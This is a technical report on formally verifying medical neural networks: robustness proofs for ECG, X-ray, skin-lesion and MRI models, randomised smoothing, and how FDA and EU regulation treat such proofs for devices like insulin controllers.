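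A developer could freeze the encoder and verify only the small classifier that takes its output. The proof would then cover small changes in the encoder's output, but it would cover noise up to a given number of millivolts at the electrode only if someone also bounded how much the encoder can amplify that noise. The gap in size matters less for wearable devices. Silva and colleagues say small networks are most needed in low-power monitors, and verifiers have the best chance of handling small networks.

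*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines whether an outsider can find out that a person's recordings were in the training data. It uses the person rather than the segment as the unit of analysis, because segments from one patient are highly correlated. For the same reason, proofs for a thousand heartbeats from one half-hour recording are much weaker evidence than proofs for a thousand heartbeats from different people, so a developer should report the results patient by patient.

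Baninajjar's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision Making* (2026), finds that a personalised network's pattern of robustness can be specific enough to an individual to reveal whether a given patient's data was used to train it, even without access to the training recordings. A manufacturer that wanted to publish detailed robustness results for each patient's detector, for instance to support a safety claim, might therefore have to protect them like medical records.

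## Medical image classifiers

A heartbeat detector takes a few hundred numbers as input, but a chest X-ray can have several million pixels. Researchers who want proofs about networks that read medical images have therefore mostly shrunk the images, the networks or both. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, computer scientists at Vanderbilt University, did so for chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin lesions in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*. The paper appears on DiSanto's website with no date, journal or conference listed, so it may not have been peer reviewed. It cites a report from December 2023, so it is no older than that.

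### X-rays of 784 pixels

The images come from MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels for quick experiments. PneumoniaMNIST is used for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and DermaMNIST for sorting skin lesions into seven types.

The team trained two networks on each dataset. One was fully connected, with two layers of 128 neurons, and the other had two convolutional layers and a final classifying layer. On the X-rays, both were right about 83% of the time. On the skin lesions, the accuracies were 69% and 71%. About 67% of the skin images show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would do almost as well.

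The networks faced two kinds of change. In the first, each pixel may shift independently by a few grey levels out of 255, as in the usual definition of local robustness. In the second, the whole image becomes lighter or darker, as it might with a different X-ray exposure:

x′_i = x_i + β for every pixel i, with −b ≤ β ≤ b

Values outside the permitted range are clipped to black or white. The limits for individual pixels ranged from 1 to 5 grey levels, and b was 5 or 10.

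For each network and limit, the team ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on each of 20 images that the network classified correctly. Each table cell therefore covers 40 runs and gives the number of proofs, counterexamples and undecided runs, in that order.

| Network | Separate pixels, smaller limit | Separate pixels, larger limit | Brightness, b = 5 | Brightness, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
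| X-ray, fully connected | 40 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| X-ray, convolutional | 40 / 0 / 0 | 38 / 1 / 1 | 31 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 19 / 15 |
| Skin, fully connected | 38 / 2 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 33 / 7 / 0 | 26 / 13 / 1 |
| Skin, convolutional | 20 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 21 / 11 | 0 / 26 / 14 |

The convolutional X-ray network was robust to small changes in individual pixels but often failed when the brightness of the whole image changed by 10 levels, or 4% of the range. Training on images with random brightness changes of about that size had not prevented these failures.

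DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent pixel noise, but their brightness limits were mostly larger than their pixel limits, which explains much of the difference. At equal limits, brightness shifts cannot expose worse failures, because independent pixel noise includes the case where every pixel rises by the same amount. The comparison is still useful to developers, because a proof for shifts of up to 3 levels does not cover an ordinary exposure change of 10.

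With a limit of 120 seconds per case, Marabou left 71 of 320 cases undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these, finding counterexamples in 62, so treating Marabou's undecided cases as probably safe would have been wrong for most of them.

The paper's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The text reports 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided runs, but the results in the comparison of the two tools add up to 406, 160 and 74. The team also says that the tools never contradicted each other. However, the fully connected skin network has 33 proofs and 7 counterexamples at b = 5, with no undecided runs. If the two tools had agreed on all 20 images, both counts would be even.

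### Scanner drift with two unknowns

Brightness often varies across an image as well. MRI scanners produce bias fields, smooth variations in intensity caused by the equipment rather than the patient's tissue. Krieg, Liu and colleagues, in *Improved bias field correction by combining Deep Learning and pre-scan information*, warn that these can make a scan harder to read or even lead to clinical misinterpretation. Nobody knows the field in advance, as *MRI bias field correction with an implicitly trained CNN* (2022) points out, so software can't simply subtract it.

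As with ECG noise, a few unknown numbers can describe the bias field if it is smooth. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) multiply each pixel by one polynomial in its position and add a second polynomial. The unknowns are the polynomials' coefficients. The constant term of the first polynomial changes the contrast, and that of the second changes the brightness.

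As an example, take a strip of four pixels with values 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A toy detector adds the two middle pixels, subtracts the two outer ones and reports a lesion if the result is above 0.4. Here the result is 0.6. Now let the scanner's sensitivity drift from left to right:

x′_i = x_i·(1 + a + d·t_i)

The position t_i is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The overall change a lies within ±0.10, and the drift per pixel d lies within ±0.04. Multiplying this out gives

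x′ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) + a·(0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) + d·(0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6)

The lists of numbers after a and d are fixed patterns, and only a and d vary. The detector's result is therefore

0.6 + 0.6·a + 1.0·d

Its lowest value is 0.6 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.50, so the detector reports the lesion under every permitted drift.

The drift changes the third pixel most, by 0.09, so a developer who used an ordinary box would have to let every pixel shift by up to 0.09. But that box also contains the strip 0.39, 0.51, 0.41, 0.29, for which the result is only 0.24, so the proof fails. The drift could never produce this strip, because it cannot brighten both ends while darkening the middle.

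The gap is much wider for real images. A box around a 28 × 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, while the set of drifts is a flat patch with four corners. A verifier could split the ranges of a and d into 100 pieces each and check all 10,000 combinations, but splitting each pixel's range in two would create about 10²³⁶ pieces.

Since the altered image is linear in a and d, one extra layer in front of the network can compute it. The extended network's only inputs are a and d, and its property is an ordinary box around them, so existing verifiers can accept it. The extra layer's weights contain the image, so each image needs its own layer. Henriksen and Lomuscio's cubic polynomials in two dimensions have 16 coefficients each, still far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a typical image.

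This works for any change that is a sum of fixed patterns. It covers a partial blur if the developer mixes the original image with a blurred copy in unknown proportions. Verifiers need further extensions to handle rotation of the patient, because the pixel values do not change linearly with the angle.

### Keeping the pixels linked

The advantage of having two unknowns disappears if the verifier turns them back into separate pixel ranges. In the toy example, the four pixels can change by at most 0.03, 0.084, 0.09 and 0.044. A verifier that keeps only these ranges has to allow for the worst combination, which lowers the result to 0.352, and the proof fails again. For brightness, Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that plain interval bounds are exactly as wide for the single unknown as for the full box around every pixel.

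The remedy is to express each neuron's bounds as formulas in a and d. In experiments, networks trained with such formulas achieved up to 31% higher certified robustness to bias fields than networks trained with plain intervals, and they were also more accurate.

A test from aviation suggests how much the choice of unknowns can matter. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) checked a Boeing network that finds 16 points on a runway in images of 112 × 112 pixels. The network has about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. When each pixel could shift separately by up to 0.001, the verifier proved none of the 20 images robust, found counterexamples for 8 and ran out of time on the other 12 after three hours each. When brightness could shift by up to 0.05, fifty times as much, it proved 16 images robust and found counterexamples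 for the other 4.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found the opposite, with more undecided runs for brightness than for separate pixels, and suggest that realistic changes can be harder to verify. Their larger limits may explain some of the difference. The way their tools search probably also contributes, because an exact check with a single unknown should be easy for a network this small. As β rises from −b to b, the network's scores follow straight lines that bend only where a neuron switches on or off or a pixel reaches black or white. A program can compare the scores at each bend and at both ends of the range. If the correct label has the highest score at all of these points, it also has the highest score everywhere in between.

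Verifiers have handled bias fields in much larger networks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a test on everyday photographs that used a network of 45,000 nodes and a bias field with 16 unknown coefficients, with a limit of five minutes per image. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reported analysing networks with up to 11 million weights and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on two collections of ordinary photographs and on fastMRI, New York University's collection of MRI data. The largest may have been trained on photographs rather than MRI scans.

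### A kidney in three dimensions

Radiotherapy planners need to know where an organ lies, so they use segmentation networks, which label every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as organ or background. Verification tools mostly assume one answer per image. In *FMitF*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) describe a project that aims to define robustness for segmentation and for networks that generate images.

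Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, verified a U-Net that outlines kidneys. This common design condenses the scan and then expands it, with direct links that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second. They trained the network on 30 cases and shrank the scans to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels. It has about 460,000 ReLUs and produces 32,768 outputs per scan.

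Their method represents a set of scans in the same way as the drift example, as a fixed scan A plus patterns G with unknown coefficients:

A + α_1·G_1 + … + α_m·G_m

A convolution is linear, so the method applies it to A and to each pattern separately. For each undecided ReLU, it uses the incomplete triangle method, which adds an unknown. Linear programs then compute the range of each voxel's score. If the range lies wholly on one side of the threshold, the voxel's label is certain; otherwise it remains undecided.

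One of the changes was beam hardening, an effect in CT scans that makes the centre of the body look darker than it should. Stuart and Duggirala dimmed the centre of one layer by between 50 and 51 grey levels. In the three scans they tested, 18, 27 and 25 voxels were certain to change their label, some of them in unaltered layers. Including each scan's few undecided voxels, the totals were 11%, 19% and 33% of the kidney. The calculations took 18, 84 and 15 hours.

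The permitted range was only one grey level wide, so running the network once with the centre dimmed by 50 would have shown almost the same changes in seconds. When the team widened the range to between 50 and 150 levels over several layers, the computer ran out of memory on all three scans. The 84-hour calculation began with one unknown and ended with 1,278. Moving along the single unknown from bend to bend, as described above for brightness, would have given an exact result, probably in a few thousand runs of the network.

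Another change, darkening, is hard to interpret because the paper's description doesn't match its example. The paper describes darkening as lowering the intensity of bright voxels by up to 1.5%, but the example reduces a voxel's intensity from 200 to between 0 and 1, which is almost black. A radiologist would regard these as different faults.

Of the 38 checks, four ran for more than a week without finishing and three ran out of memory. Only three proved that every voxel keeps its label, all on the same scan with one voxel altered. At this resolution, a kidney covers roughly 75 to 175 voxels, so one voxel can be more than 1% of the organ, and a label change at the kidney's edge is not surprising.

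The fastMRI analysis came four years before Stuart and Duggirala's work, which they describe as the first robustness verification of a network for medical images. They also say that the standard language for stating properties cannot express beam hardening, because many voxels depend on one unknown. The extra layer in front of the network solves that problem, as it did for bias fields in the 2022 competition. Stuart and Duggirala could not get α,β-CROWN to work on their network, and its developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

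### The distance to clinical networks

The table includes the aircraft network because its segmentation task is similar.

| | DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam | Stuart and Duggirala | Kouvaros and colleagues, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 112 × 112 |
| Network | 256 ReLUs in two layers (fully connected version) | About 460,000 ReLUs | 75 layers, about 1.6 million nonlinear elements |
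| Largest change | 5 grey levels per pixel, or 10 for the whole image | 50 altered voxels, or one dimmed layer | 0.05 |
| Proved robust | 65% of runs | 3 of 38 checks | 112 of 120 checks |
| Undecided | 12% of runs | 7 of 38 checks unfinished | None |
| Time per check | Up to 120 seconds in Marabou | 44 minutes to 159 hours | Up to 3 hours |

Manufacturers seldom publish the size of the network inside a product, so research models are the easier comparison. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of CheXNet, a 2017 pneumonia detector with 121 layers. CheXNet reads images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 64 times as many pixels as those in the MedMNIST experiments. Larger test images are available, and the University of Bamberg (2025) describes a benchmark that runs ten common architectures on 12 medical datasets at several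 resolutions.

Stuart and Duggirala want to handle scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, which have 4,096 times as many voxels as their current scans. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of voxels, their quickest check would take 125 days.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that verification suits only small networks and that testing and statistical methods are preferable for larger ones. This is a fair assessment of proofs with an unknown for every pixel, but it is too pessimistic for proofs that cover only a few smooth changes to the image, given the aircraft and fastMRI results.

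### Voting over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the device makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common answer. This works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers and doesn't analyse its neurons.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 in each pixel, and the network answers "pneumonia" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.3% of all possible noisy copies would get the same answer. The other 0.7% could, at worst, all lie in one direction, starting 2.46 standard deviations from the image. If the image moves towards them by less than that, more than half of its noisy copies still get the answer "pneumonia". The guaranteed distance is therefore

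r = 2.46·σ = 0.246

where distance means the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

The device has to use the vote for its diagnoses because the guarantee doesn't cover the original network, which may still be fragile. Each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and every diagnosis takes 1,000 runs of the network. Noise of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels per pixel, which may hide a faint nodule from the network. A developer would therefore have to measure the vote's accuracy separately.

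Certificates based on pixel noise give little protection against a change in exposure. Shifting every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by β moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 28·β, so a certificate with a radius of about 0.246 covers uniform shifts of up to 0.0088, or about 2 grey levels. In a 224 × 224 image, the same radius covers only about a quarter of a grey level.

Randomising the brightness itself works better. If each copy gets a random uniform shift with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same argument covers shifts of up to 0.123, or 31 grey levels, whatever the size of the image. The argument relies on shifts adding together, so it fails for images in which many pixels are already black or white.

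Another statistical approach estimates how often realistic disturbances cause errors, but gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues measured this for two standard networks on PathMNIST, a MedMNIST dataset of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. Under random disturbances, its average accuracy fell to 66% for defocus, 40% for motion blur, and 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but about the same under motion blur, at 41%. The paper does not report the strength of the disturbances, so these rates can't be converted into a tolerance for a real microscope.

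### New hospitals and shortcuts in the data

A network can be robust around every image from one hospital and still fail on images from another. Stuart and Duggirala cite earlier research on a pneumonia detector that could perform significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. They suggest that differences in equipment, image processing or diagnostic protocols may be responsible.

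The network may also have learned a shortcut. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A network trained there could learn to report pneumonia whenever it finds the mark. The mark stays in place when the brightness changes, so the network could pass every brightness check. At a hospital whose machines print no mark, the network would miss patients with pneumonia.

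This is a serious objection to using local robustness as evidence that a network is ready for new hospitals. But some differences between hospitals are in how images are acquired, and a developer can specify and limit these. The PathMNIST results suggest that blur and brightness alone can cause many errors. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also cite research in which networks gave different answers for repeated photographs of the same unchanged skin lesion.

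To set realistic limits, a hospital could scan the same test object on its old and new machines and measure the differences in brightness, contrast and drift. The developer could then check the network for every change within those limits. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), which simulates realistic image faults for 12 datasets and nine types of imaging, could help the developer choose which changes to include.

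Some shortcuts can be tested too, if someone suspects them. For the mark in the corner, let C be the pixels where it appears and a the original image. The property is

for all x with 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for i in C, and x_i = a_i elsewhere: the label stays the same

If the mark in the corner covers 4 × 4 pixels, the verification problem has only 16 unknowns, although each can take any pixel value. A counterexample would show the developer that changing the corner alone can change the diagnosis. A proof would rule this out for that image, but it would not detect a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as the texture left by one manufacturer's processing.

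Differences between patients are much harder to specify. No short formula turns an X-ray of a young adult's lungs into one of an older patient with scarring from earlier disease. A hospital has to measure how well the network handles such patients by counting its errors on local images with confirmed diagnoses. It could then run the robustness checks on the images the network classified correctly, so that the proofs would at least start from images of its own patients, taken on its own machines.

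## What regulators ask for, and whether any submission relied on a proof

Before selling an image classifier or an insulin controller, a manufacturer normally has to give a regulator or an independent assessor evidence that the product is safe and works. No publicly known device submission has relied on a proof about a neural network, and neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor EU law requires one. Much of the evidence manufacturers are expected to provide, such as results in patients, cannot come from a proof, but a manufacturer could use one to show that it has controlled a particular hazard.

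### Which software needs a submission

The FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). US law excludes some software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support. The Congressional Research Service and Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) describe the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

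- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern from a device that records signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The classifiers for X-rays, skin photographs, ECGs and EEGs fail the first condition, so they are devices. The leukaemia classifier probably fails it too, because its gene readings come from a laboratory test. An insulin controller is also a device because it operates a pump instead of advising a professional. A heart-disease risk score for doctors might qualify for the exclusion. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the FDA generally does not treat occasional measurements, such as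 routine vital signs, as a pattern.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis recommender, is harder to classify. Software that issues a specific treatment directive fails the third condition, but since January 2026 the FDA's policy has been not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. The AI Clinician recommends one treatment out of 25. Because doctors disagree about the right doses, its developers would struggle to argue that no other treatment was appropriate. They would have a better chance of avoiding the device rules if the software showed several reasonable options and the reasons for each.

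Urgency also counts against a sepsis recommender. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that the FDA no longer automatically excludes urgent decisions under the third condition, but still considers urgency under the fourth. A doctor in a hurry may follow the software without checking its reasoning.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), for the fourth condition the FDA asks if the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, whether or not AI produced it. A proof that the vasopressor dose never exceeds a limit would not help much, because it does not explain why the network chose a particular dose. If a recommender qualifies for the exclusion, its developer makes no submission, so the FDA would not review a proof about the hazards clinicians want ruled out.

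### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft and may change before it is final. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency moved it to the top tier on 1 October 2026 for the next twelve months.

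The FDA (2025) explains in the draft's introduction that guidance contains recommendations and creates no legal duties unless it cites a law or regulation. The table lists some of the main recommendations and what a proof could add to each.

| Part of the submission | What the FDA recommends | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | List the hazards in normal and fault conditions, and explain how the design controls them | Evidence that a stated dangerous output cannot occur |
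| Data | Test on patients who represent the intended users, generally from sites that supplied no training data | Nothing |
| Model description | Give enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model | Nothing, but the proof needs the exact weights |
| Validation | Show that the device consistently meets its performance specifications and that users can operate it safely | Evidence for specifications that are formulas, such as a maximum dose |
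| Labelling | Report accuracy with confidence intervals, results for subgroups, and known limitations | The range of inputs that the proof covers |

One hazard of an insulin controller that uses the monotone glucose predictor is that the forecast wrongly rises with the dose, which makes the controller give more insulin. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer would list the sign limits on the weights as the risk control and attach the program that checks the signs. An FDA reviewer with the weights could repeat that check in seconds. The manufacturer would need to show separately that the forecasts are accurate enough for dosing.

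The manufacturer would also have to identify the network precisely. Two specialists who separately train a model from the same description will usually get different weights. Both networks might pass the sign check, but a solver's proof about one would not apply to the other. A digital fingerprint of the network, like the one in the vancomycin case, would solve this.

The draft also covers shortcuts in training data. The FDA's example is a ruler in photographs of melanoma, which a network could learn to treat as a sign of cancer. To expose such problems, the agency recommends independent test data from several sites and suggests three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If the developer already suspects the ruler, a verifier can also run the same check as for a mark in the corner of an X-ray.

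Testing at independent sites is difficult for the seizure and arrhythmia detectors because each patient has a separate network. A manufacturer can test its training procedure on patients at new hospitals, but a future patient's network does not exist until that patient's data arrives. A proof could be especially useful here, because the manufacturer could run a verifier on each new network and refuse to activate any that fails.

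The same approach would work for updates. Under US law, a manufacturer's submission can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. A plan for the glucose predictor could allow retraining on new patients' data as long as the new network passes the sign check and an accuracy test. If the plan used a solver instead of the sign check, it would also have to state what happens when the solver runs out of time, and the safe choice is to keep the old network.

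Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A proof that a new network is correct on every input that the old one gets right would suit this comparison well. But the older device often belongs to a competitor, which is unlikely to share the network's weights. Such a proof is therefore more practical for a manufacturer that wants to compress or update its own network.

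Older FDA guidance also leaves room for proofs. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the agency accepts that only the simplest programs can be tested exhaustively, and it recommends analysis and inspection alongside testing, but no specific technique. Testing is still necessary because the quality rules cited in the 2025 draft call for tests of finished units under real or simulated conditions of use.

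The draft encourages manufacturers with new validation methods to discuss them with the agency early, through its Q-Submission Program. A manufacturer with a proof should probably do so. Reviewers could reasonably ask how the manufacturer chose the input ranges, whether an independent program had checked the solver's answer, and whether the proof accounts for rounding in the device.

For generative AI, the FDA is considering a different kind of evidence. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in June 2026 that the agency had authorised any generative device. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency thinks exhaustive testing of bounded inputs and outputs may be impractical for such devices. The agency may instead assess them somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with tests of knowledge and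 safe behaviour followed by confirmation in clinical use. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A proof, by contrast, settles one narrow question before anyone uses the device.

### Binding rules for insulin controllers

Insulin controllers must also meet special controls, which are legally binding conditions for a specific type of device. The FDA created this type, called an interoperable automated glycemic controller, in an order of 13 December 2019. The regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, covers devices that automatically calculate drug doses from glucose and other measurements and command a connected pump. The FDA lists the 510(k) as the submission route.

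The special controls require clinical data that represent the intended users and a study showing that users can operate the controller safely. The manufacturer must have a strategy for secure communication with the sensor and pump, and must show that treatment stays safe if communication fails. It must also trace each hazard to a control and show that it has validated every control in the final design. The regulation does not list formal proof among the requirements.

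A proof could help trace hazards to controls. If the hazard is an excessive dose and the control is a cap in the software, a proof that no dose exceeds the cap is strong evidence that the control works. But even a closed-loop proof for thousands of virtual patients would not meet the requirement for clinical data.

When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, the first controller of this type, it warned that the system could calculate a wrong dose or deliver insulin late. It also listed lost communication and cyberattacks among the risks, according to MobiHealthNews. A proof about a dosing network would address only the risk of a wrong dose, and it would need a specification of which doses are wrong.

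Ordinary code handles many of the other risks, and it is often easier to verify. The Omnipod 5, another automated system, switches to a limited mode when it has received no sensor data for 20 minutes. In that mode the user gets no more than the pre-programmed basal insulin, as Innolitics describes. Let k be the number of minutes since the last valid reading, u the insulin rate and b the programmed basal rate. While automated delivery is on, the property is

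if k ≥ 20, then u ≤ b

A reading is due every five minutes, so a simplified version of the software needs to count only up to four missed readings. Three modes (manual, automated and limited) and five possible counts give 15 combinations. A model checker could examine all of them and every permitted move between them almost instantly. The real software has more states, such as sensor warm-up, but checking them is still a far smaller task than verifying a network with thousands of weights. The rule alone does not prevent hypoglycaemia, because the basal rate can be too high for someone who has just exercised.

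### Europe and the standard for formal methods

In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses most higher-risk devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation, and to carry out a clinical evaluation. "Verification" here means checking that the software meets its specification, which manufacturers usually do by testing. The regulation does not prescribe a method, so manufacturers may include a formal proof but do not have to.

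Article 15 of the EU's AI Act adds robustness duties for high-risk systems, although these do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. The insulin shield that limits each dose according to the insulin still active would be an example of a fail-safe. The article also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A proof of local robustness covers such inputs within its stated distance.

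However, the article sets neither such a distance nor a minimum share of patients for whom the answer must be robust. A manufacturer could prove robustness to a change of one grey level in an X-ray and claim to have addressed the requirement. The notified body would have to judge whether one grey level reflects real differences between machines.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It gives manufacturers and assessors a common vocabulary for the properties and methods but does not set a pass mark for a medical product.

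Official status would make ISO/IEC 24029-2 more useful. If the FDA recognises a standard, a manufacturer can declare conformity to it and may need to submit less supporting detail. If the EU harmonises a standard, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. It is unclear whether either has happened for ISO/IEC 24029-2. For managing risk, the FDA's draft refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 and to AAMI CR34971, which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. Both help a manufacturer decide which hazards matter. It has to decide this before it can choose a property to prove.

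### A simulator in place of animals

A closed-loop proof depends on a patient model, and the FDA already accepts evidence from one. In 2008 it agreed that tests in the UVA/Padova simulator could replace animal trials of insulin controllers. A developer can run a controller on the simulator's virtual patients and use the results to support a request to test it in people.

This precedent is useful but limited to one decision. Animal trials help establish whether a controller is safe enough to try on volunteers under close supervision. If the simulator misrepresents how people respond to insulin, doctors can discover this during the trial and stop it. After a product goes on sale, patients use it at home, often while asleep, and nobody may be watching. The FDA therefore has good reason to accept a model when deciding whether to allow a trial and still require clinical data before a product goes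 on sale.

A closed-loop proof would fit best at the same early stage. It could add to the simulations, because it covers every meal and sensor error within its limits, while simulations cover only a sample. But it would not replace them, because the overnight insulin proof covered only one virtual patient, and running the simulator on hundreds tests far more variation in physiology.

The FDA's acceptance also applies to a particular simulator. A manufacturer who simplified the simulator's equations to make a proof possible, as in the overnight proof, would need to show that the simplified version still predicts glucose well enough. In its 2025 draft, the FDA similarly asks manufacturers to explain how they generated any synthetic data, which includes data from computer simulations, and why the data are fit for the purpose.

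### Proofs about conventional device software

Formal methods have a longer history in conventional software than in neural networks, because engineers can often write down exactly what a conventional program should do. Around 2011, engineers from the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania used a model checker to verify a reference design for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. Some of the agency's staff know these methods well. But the reference design was a research example, so this work is not evidence that a manufacturer has used a proof to get a pump approved.

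*The Future of Safety for Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a 2026 post by the formal verification vendor Runtime Verification, argues that device makers should add machine-checked proofs to their evidence. It reports that firmware problems led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in the United States between 1990 and 2000, or 41% of recalls in that period. Correcting a fault in an implant can require surgery, so preventing faults before sale matters more for implants than for apps.

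The recall figures show that testing missed serious faults, but not how many of them a proof would have caught. Some could have been errors in the specification, which a proof based on that specification would also have missed. The post also claims that proofs can show a controller stays within the limits in its hazard file "regardless of input". That is realistic for a limit on the pump's commands, but a proof about the patient's glucose would again need a patient model.

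The post names no device submission that included such a proof. This is weak evidence that no well-known example exists, because a company selling this service would have a strong commercial reason to mention a successful one, but its customers may not allow it to discuss their submissions. It remains unclear whether a proof about conventional software has ever supported a successful submission.

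### What the public record shows about approved devices

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a letter and usually a short summary, but not the full submission. The table lists the main clinical study for each of two insulin controllers and two devices that read images or heart signals.

| Device | Purpose | Main clinical study | Is the algorithm a neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Insulin delivery | 168 people over six months | Probably not |
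| iLet | Insulin delivery | 326 people over 13 weeks | Probably not |
| IDx-DR | Detecting diabetic eye disease | 900 people at ten primary-care sites | Yes, in part |
| Apple's ECG app | Detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm | About 600 people | Unclear |

These studies measured glucose control or counted correct and incorrect answers, and none is a proof about an algorithm. Manufacturers also submit software documentation and bench tests, which the FDA's summaries usually describe only briefly.

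The insulin controllers probably had no neural network to prove anything about. Kovatchev says the University of Virginia's 2024 trial was the first in which an extensively trained neural network delivered insulin. If so, Control-IQ and the iLet, whose main trials came earlier, do not dose with such a network. The FDA (2020) file for Control-IQ's June 2020 clearance contains no mention of training data, which is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it. The entry for a more recent version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, also has nothing under AI.

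A later insulin controller used Control-IQ as its point of comparison. Innolitics reports that the controller's submission relied on a clinical study and on meeting the special controls. The study mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that results were not worse by more than a set margin. Because this test compares average results in patients, it reveals little about rare failures.

Image classifiers are a better place to look for proofs about networks, because radiology has so many AI devices. But image networks are among the hardest to verify, and most of the published medical proofs used heavily downscaled images. Manufacturers could not have produced most of these proofs for a full-size network, even if the FDA had asked for them. Dosing networks are often small enough to verify, but few if any have reached the market.

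A manufacturer may have submitted a proof without any public record of it, because submissions are confidential and a summary of a few pages could easily leave out a solver's result in the risk assessment. A manufacturer may also use a verifier to find faults during development and never mention it to the regulator. But a manufacturer that wants to rely on a proof has no published case to follow yet, and would have to agree with the regulator on what the proof must cover.
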